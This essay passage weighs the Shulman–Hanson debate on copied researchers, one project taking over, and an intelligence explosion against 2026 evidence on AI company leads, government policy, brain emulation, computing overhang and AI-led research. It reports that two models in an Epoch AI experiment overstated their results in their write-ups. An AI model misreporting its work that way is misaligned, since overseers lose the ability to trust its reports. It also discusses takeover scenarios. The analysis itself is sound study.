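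Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. Farmers have always faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and an emulation could likewise agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Clans would already need property law to protect them from other clans, so extending it to dealings among their own copies would take little extra effort. Hanson allowed that organisations might grow somewhat larger, but he saw no reason for them to grow until one covered the world.

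Hanson is persuasive about the long run, where a group that keeps resetting its members will struggle to learn many trades at once. That may not matter for a crash project that lasts six months. His contracts have the same problem as the Alices, because a copy that accepted the terms at the start may feel differently on the last day. Neither man had any evidence about how copies of one person would treat each other, and there is still none, since nobody has emulated a human brain.

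### Leads and leaks among AI companies

The closest available test is the race between companies building de novo AI, which so far fits Hanson's guess that a leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test results. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, compared with the six months Shulman's question had assumed.

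The leading companies' models are also closely matched. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, which means the first-placed company's model should win only about 53% of its contests with the fourth's.

Open-weight models give another measure of how fast knowledge spreads. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer where it matters most. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.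 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026.

These gaps close partly because companies learn from one another's products. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and sells it widely, and the others work out what it did and copy it. Hanson expected something close to this.

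Shulman was right about how the leading developers would sell their work. Epoch AI's tables list nearly all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under "API access", meaning customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights. The business can grow very quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that Anthropic reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early. But several companies are doing this at once, and quite openly, whereas Shulman's project would have hidden the source of its novels and games, giving competitors much less to study.

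All these measures also depend on what companies choose to show. Epoch AI lists one Google DeepMind system, an AI mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score. A project that followed Shulman's plan would keep its best model for its own research, so the model would not appear in public rankings.

A short lead doesn't guarantee safety either, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed would do 250 years of work in three months. The leads since 2023 arose while people still directed most of the research, so they support Hanson's account of ordinary competition but can't show what would happen after the change Shulman described.

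### Governments and the AI companies

By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalised any leading AI company, but it had moved closer to them. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). At the end of September President Trump signed another order, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, and technology companies signed a separate accord (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

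Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the government sees AI as more than an ordinary industry, but it falls far short of seizing the technology.

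Nationalisation remains a proposal, and its supporters do not all share Shulman's reasons. InternetUA's *Якщо "бульбашка" ШІ лусне* (2026) reported on an August Guardian article in which Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested that the United States consider taking over OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable. They were thinking of rescuing useful but unprofitable firms, whereas Shulman expected the state to take over a firm that had become too powerful. The columnist Ackerman came closer to Shulman's view in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such demands and describes them as a familiar reaction to every major technological revolution.

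None of this refutes Shulman, because his prediction was conditional. He assumed a technology that could replace almost all human workers and overturn the military balance, and a president who understood that. AI has done neither yet. The second condition makes his claim hard to test, since one can always say that a president who left the companies alone had not understood. His cartel also depends on copies that can run the whole research programme without people, act in the physical world, and pass loyalty tests that their makers have good reason to trust. No company has demonstrated these capabilities. Hanson's peaceful evictions are just as untested, because they depend on emulated workers accepting that they will die when their skills go out of date.

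## Does the argument hold for AI that was not copied from brains?

Shulman's 2008 argument applied only if somebody built a working emulation. He did not say that emulation would come before AI designed from scratch, and he probably thought it wouldn't.

The clearest statement dates from 2011, when a reader of the superorganisms paper complained on LessWrong that Shulman and Hanson both presumed emulations would matter economically. Someone replied that the paper explored what would follow if emulation came first, and that it "probably won't." The reply is almost certainly Shulman's, because whoever wrote it was answering for the paper and he was its only author.

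In an older comment under "Emulations Go Foom", someone, very probably Shulman, gave seven reasons to study the subject, in reply to a reader named Tim who thought it not worth discussing. One reason was that a hard or soft takeoff in emulations would suggest what to look for in "initially hand-coded AI". Shulman used the same odd phrase in his signed comment about sped-up emulations building such an AI. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed emulations and hand-coded AI together, as software that designs its own successors whether or not it began as a copy of a brain.

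### Where brain emulation stands

Shulman's doubts about emulation have held up well. The most advanced emulations are still of worms and flies, and they can't learn.

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Six months earlier a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had connected a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the body walks and grooms itself, but the replica can't form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections. Dueweke (2025) describes a much larger simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons. It doesn't copy any particular mouse, because nobody has mapped a complete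 mouse brain.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall from about $16,000 in 1986 to about $1 by 2030. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping all of them would still cost close to $100 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost roughly $4 billion with a well-chosen set of microscopes. Its author worries more about learning, because researchers need to watch a synapse in a living brain to find out how it changes over hours or days, and the methods that can image single synapses destroy the tissue. The author expects AI as capable as people to arrive before brain emulation.

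### What carries over to trained models

The AI that did arrive consists of trained models. The argument about copying applies fully to them, since a company can start another copy whenever it has free machines.

Shulman's point about speed applies only in part. A model that produces a hundred tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) writes about thirty times as fast as a person talks, well short of Shulman's thousandfold speedup. His emulated engineer could also study at that speed, but today's models gain most of their lasting skills in training runs, which the company has to wait for.

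Human-level skill on the first day does not carry over to trained models. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that emulation has a sharp threshold, below which the software is of little use and above which the owner has a working person with all of that person's skills. Trained models instead became excellent at some tasks while they were still poor at others. For a company, software therefore becomes cheaper than hiring an engineer one task at a time, not for the whole job on a single day, and people go on doing the remaining tasks.

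This weakens the case for a sudden start, though not necessarily for an explosion. By 2023, Shulman had adjusted his argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel that an intelligence explosion has to start with systems weaker than a human researcher, and that the explosion is already far along by the time AI matches people at everything. He focused on how much AI added to the work of the existing research staff. He also extended the feedback loop to factories and robots.

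Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, starts from a similar observation. In an exchange summarised in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He concluded that the world would get some warning, because world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

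### Training brings its own overhang

The hardware argument changes most. When Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that an early AI would leave little computing to spare for copies, they were thinking about the computing needed to run it. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, and once training ends, the same machines can run copies.

The computer that trained a standard language model could run roughly 520,000 copies of it, if training took 100 days on 15 trillion tokens and each copy generates ten tokens a second. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two. Whatever the model's size, the computer could therefore generate about three tokens in the time it took to train on one, or about 45 trillion in 100 days.

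The true number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, and a model may need many tokens to solve one hard problem. But a leading developer also owns more machines than it uses for a single training run, and Chan and colleagues' estimate, in the millions, covers all of them.

Emulations would be far scarcer on today's hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. The author uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million such chips, or their equivalent, by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations. Shulman's "many millions of copies" fits trained models much better than the emulations he was writing about.

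### Is the feedback strong enough?

The key number is still a, the returns to research, which Shulman left open. Epoch AI's best data on it came from computer vision. In that field, each time the number of researchers doubled, the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halved about 1.4 times. When a field grows at a steady percentage rate, its total research to date grows at the same rate as its workforce, so 1.4 can stand in for a.

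A value of 1.4 may not be enough for runaway growth, although it first appears to be. The researchers had more computers every year as well as more colleagues, and some of their progress came from the extra computers. In an explosion driven by software alone, the hardware stays fixed.

Suppose that language-model algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and the computing available for experiments grows fourfold. These were typical guesses in early 2025. Let p be the share of progress that depends on computing. With the hardware fixed, the effective value of a is then:

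a = (1 − p) · ln 3.5 / [p · ln 4 + (1 − p) · ln 1.6]

One way to guess p is to ask researchers how much their work would slow down if they had a tenth of their computing power. If they say it would slow by a factor of 2.5, p is 0.4.

| Assumption | Effective a |
|---|---|
| Computing makes no difference (p = 0) | 2.7 |
| A tenth of the computing slows research 2.5 times (p = 0.4) | 0.9 |
| A tenth of the computing slows research 3 times (p = 0.48) | 0.7 |
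| p = 0.4, and each efficiency gain counts double because the models also become more capable | 1.8 |

Some of the results are above 1 and others are below it, and small changes in the guesses move them from one side to the other. The results also apply only if the project uses its gains to run researchers faster. If it can only run more of them, every value in the table drops by about 30%, because extra researchers get in one another's way.

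The formula may also be too generous because it sets no limit on what extra researchers can achieve with fixed hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tested for such a limit using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing fairly easily in the basic version of the model, but not in a second version that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier. Four companies over ten years is not much data, and the answer depends on which version of the model one prefers.

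People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Sceptics answer that AI has so far advanced by increasing everything together, and see no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than hardware. Neither side can settle the question from the trend lines, because they come from years when people did nearly all the research.

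### AI doing AI research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published more direct evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It found that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

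This is very fast progress in skills that AI research needs, but it doesn't show how much AI is speeding up that research, because a model can finish long tasks without making the next model arrive sooner.

Anthropic came closer to measuring the loop in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

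If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This arithmetic may be the best reason to take Shulman's argument seriously for trained models, because the feedback stays modest for a long time and then strengthens quickly as the last human tasks disappear.

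Some of those tasks are proving difficult. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported on an experiment in which models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. They had already seen the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

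One task can't represent all of AI research, but this one tests the ability to have a new idea about the design and make it work. Shulman assumed this ability when he assumed a copied engineer. A laboratory with models that were superb at coding but weak at this would still need its human researchers, though the models would speed up their work a great deal.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that claims of sustained explosive growth need unusually strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that growth runs into physical limits. He also argues that exponential increases in computing have tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

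He also warns against extending a steep curve. A 1960 model of accelerating growth fitted world population well, but it predicted an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad accepts much of what Hanson and Shulman described about emulation. He writes that the first emulations might improve rapidly as engineers simplify the neural model or scan more people, but he sees no reason for those gains to continue all the way to superintelligence.

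His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it with much more research. In his 2023 interview, Shulman had drawn the opposite lesson from the same study, that ideas did become harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop in which the output does the research. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and in those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output.

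This is a strong reply on that point, though better chips, unlike better software, need factories that take years to build. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds.

Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than Shulman's, that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Shulman's argument depends only on having more and faster researchers of roughly human ability. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection about bottlenecks does apply to Shulman, and the dispute over computing shows that nobody has answered it yet.

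### How retrospectives score the debate

The most careful attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after it began. Its author searched the e-book for predictions that events had since tested, and phrased each one so that Yudkowsky agreed with it and Hanson disagreed.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which he thought hopeless and Hanson thought promising. He also did better on whether AI would come before emulation, but the author gives him little credit for this because both men had been very unsure about dates.

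Hanson did better on three questions that bear more closely on whether one project could take over. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ so much that they could not easily share knowledge or improvements. But most of the field settled on a single design, and engineers routinely reuse parts of one model in another. Yudkowsky also thought that algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. The author concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

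These side predictions don't test whether AI that does its own research will take off, and they were scored before the evidence from 2026 was available. Scott Alexander judged Yudkowsky more favorably in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced so much faster than brain uploading, and that Christiano now made the better case for gradual change.

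Neither retrospective scores Shulman, who has no obvious place in a contest between Hanson and Yudkowsky. His 2011 comment puts him with Yudkowsky on emulation, but he was closer to Hanson on computing power, because he had called hardware the limiting resource once a project can copy its researchers.
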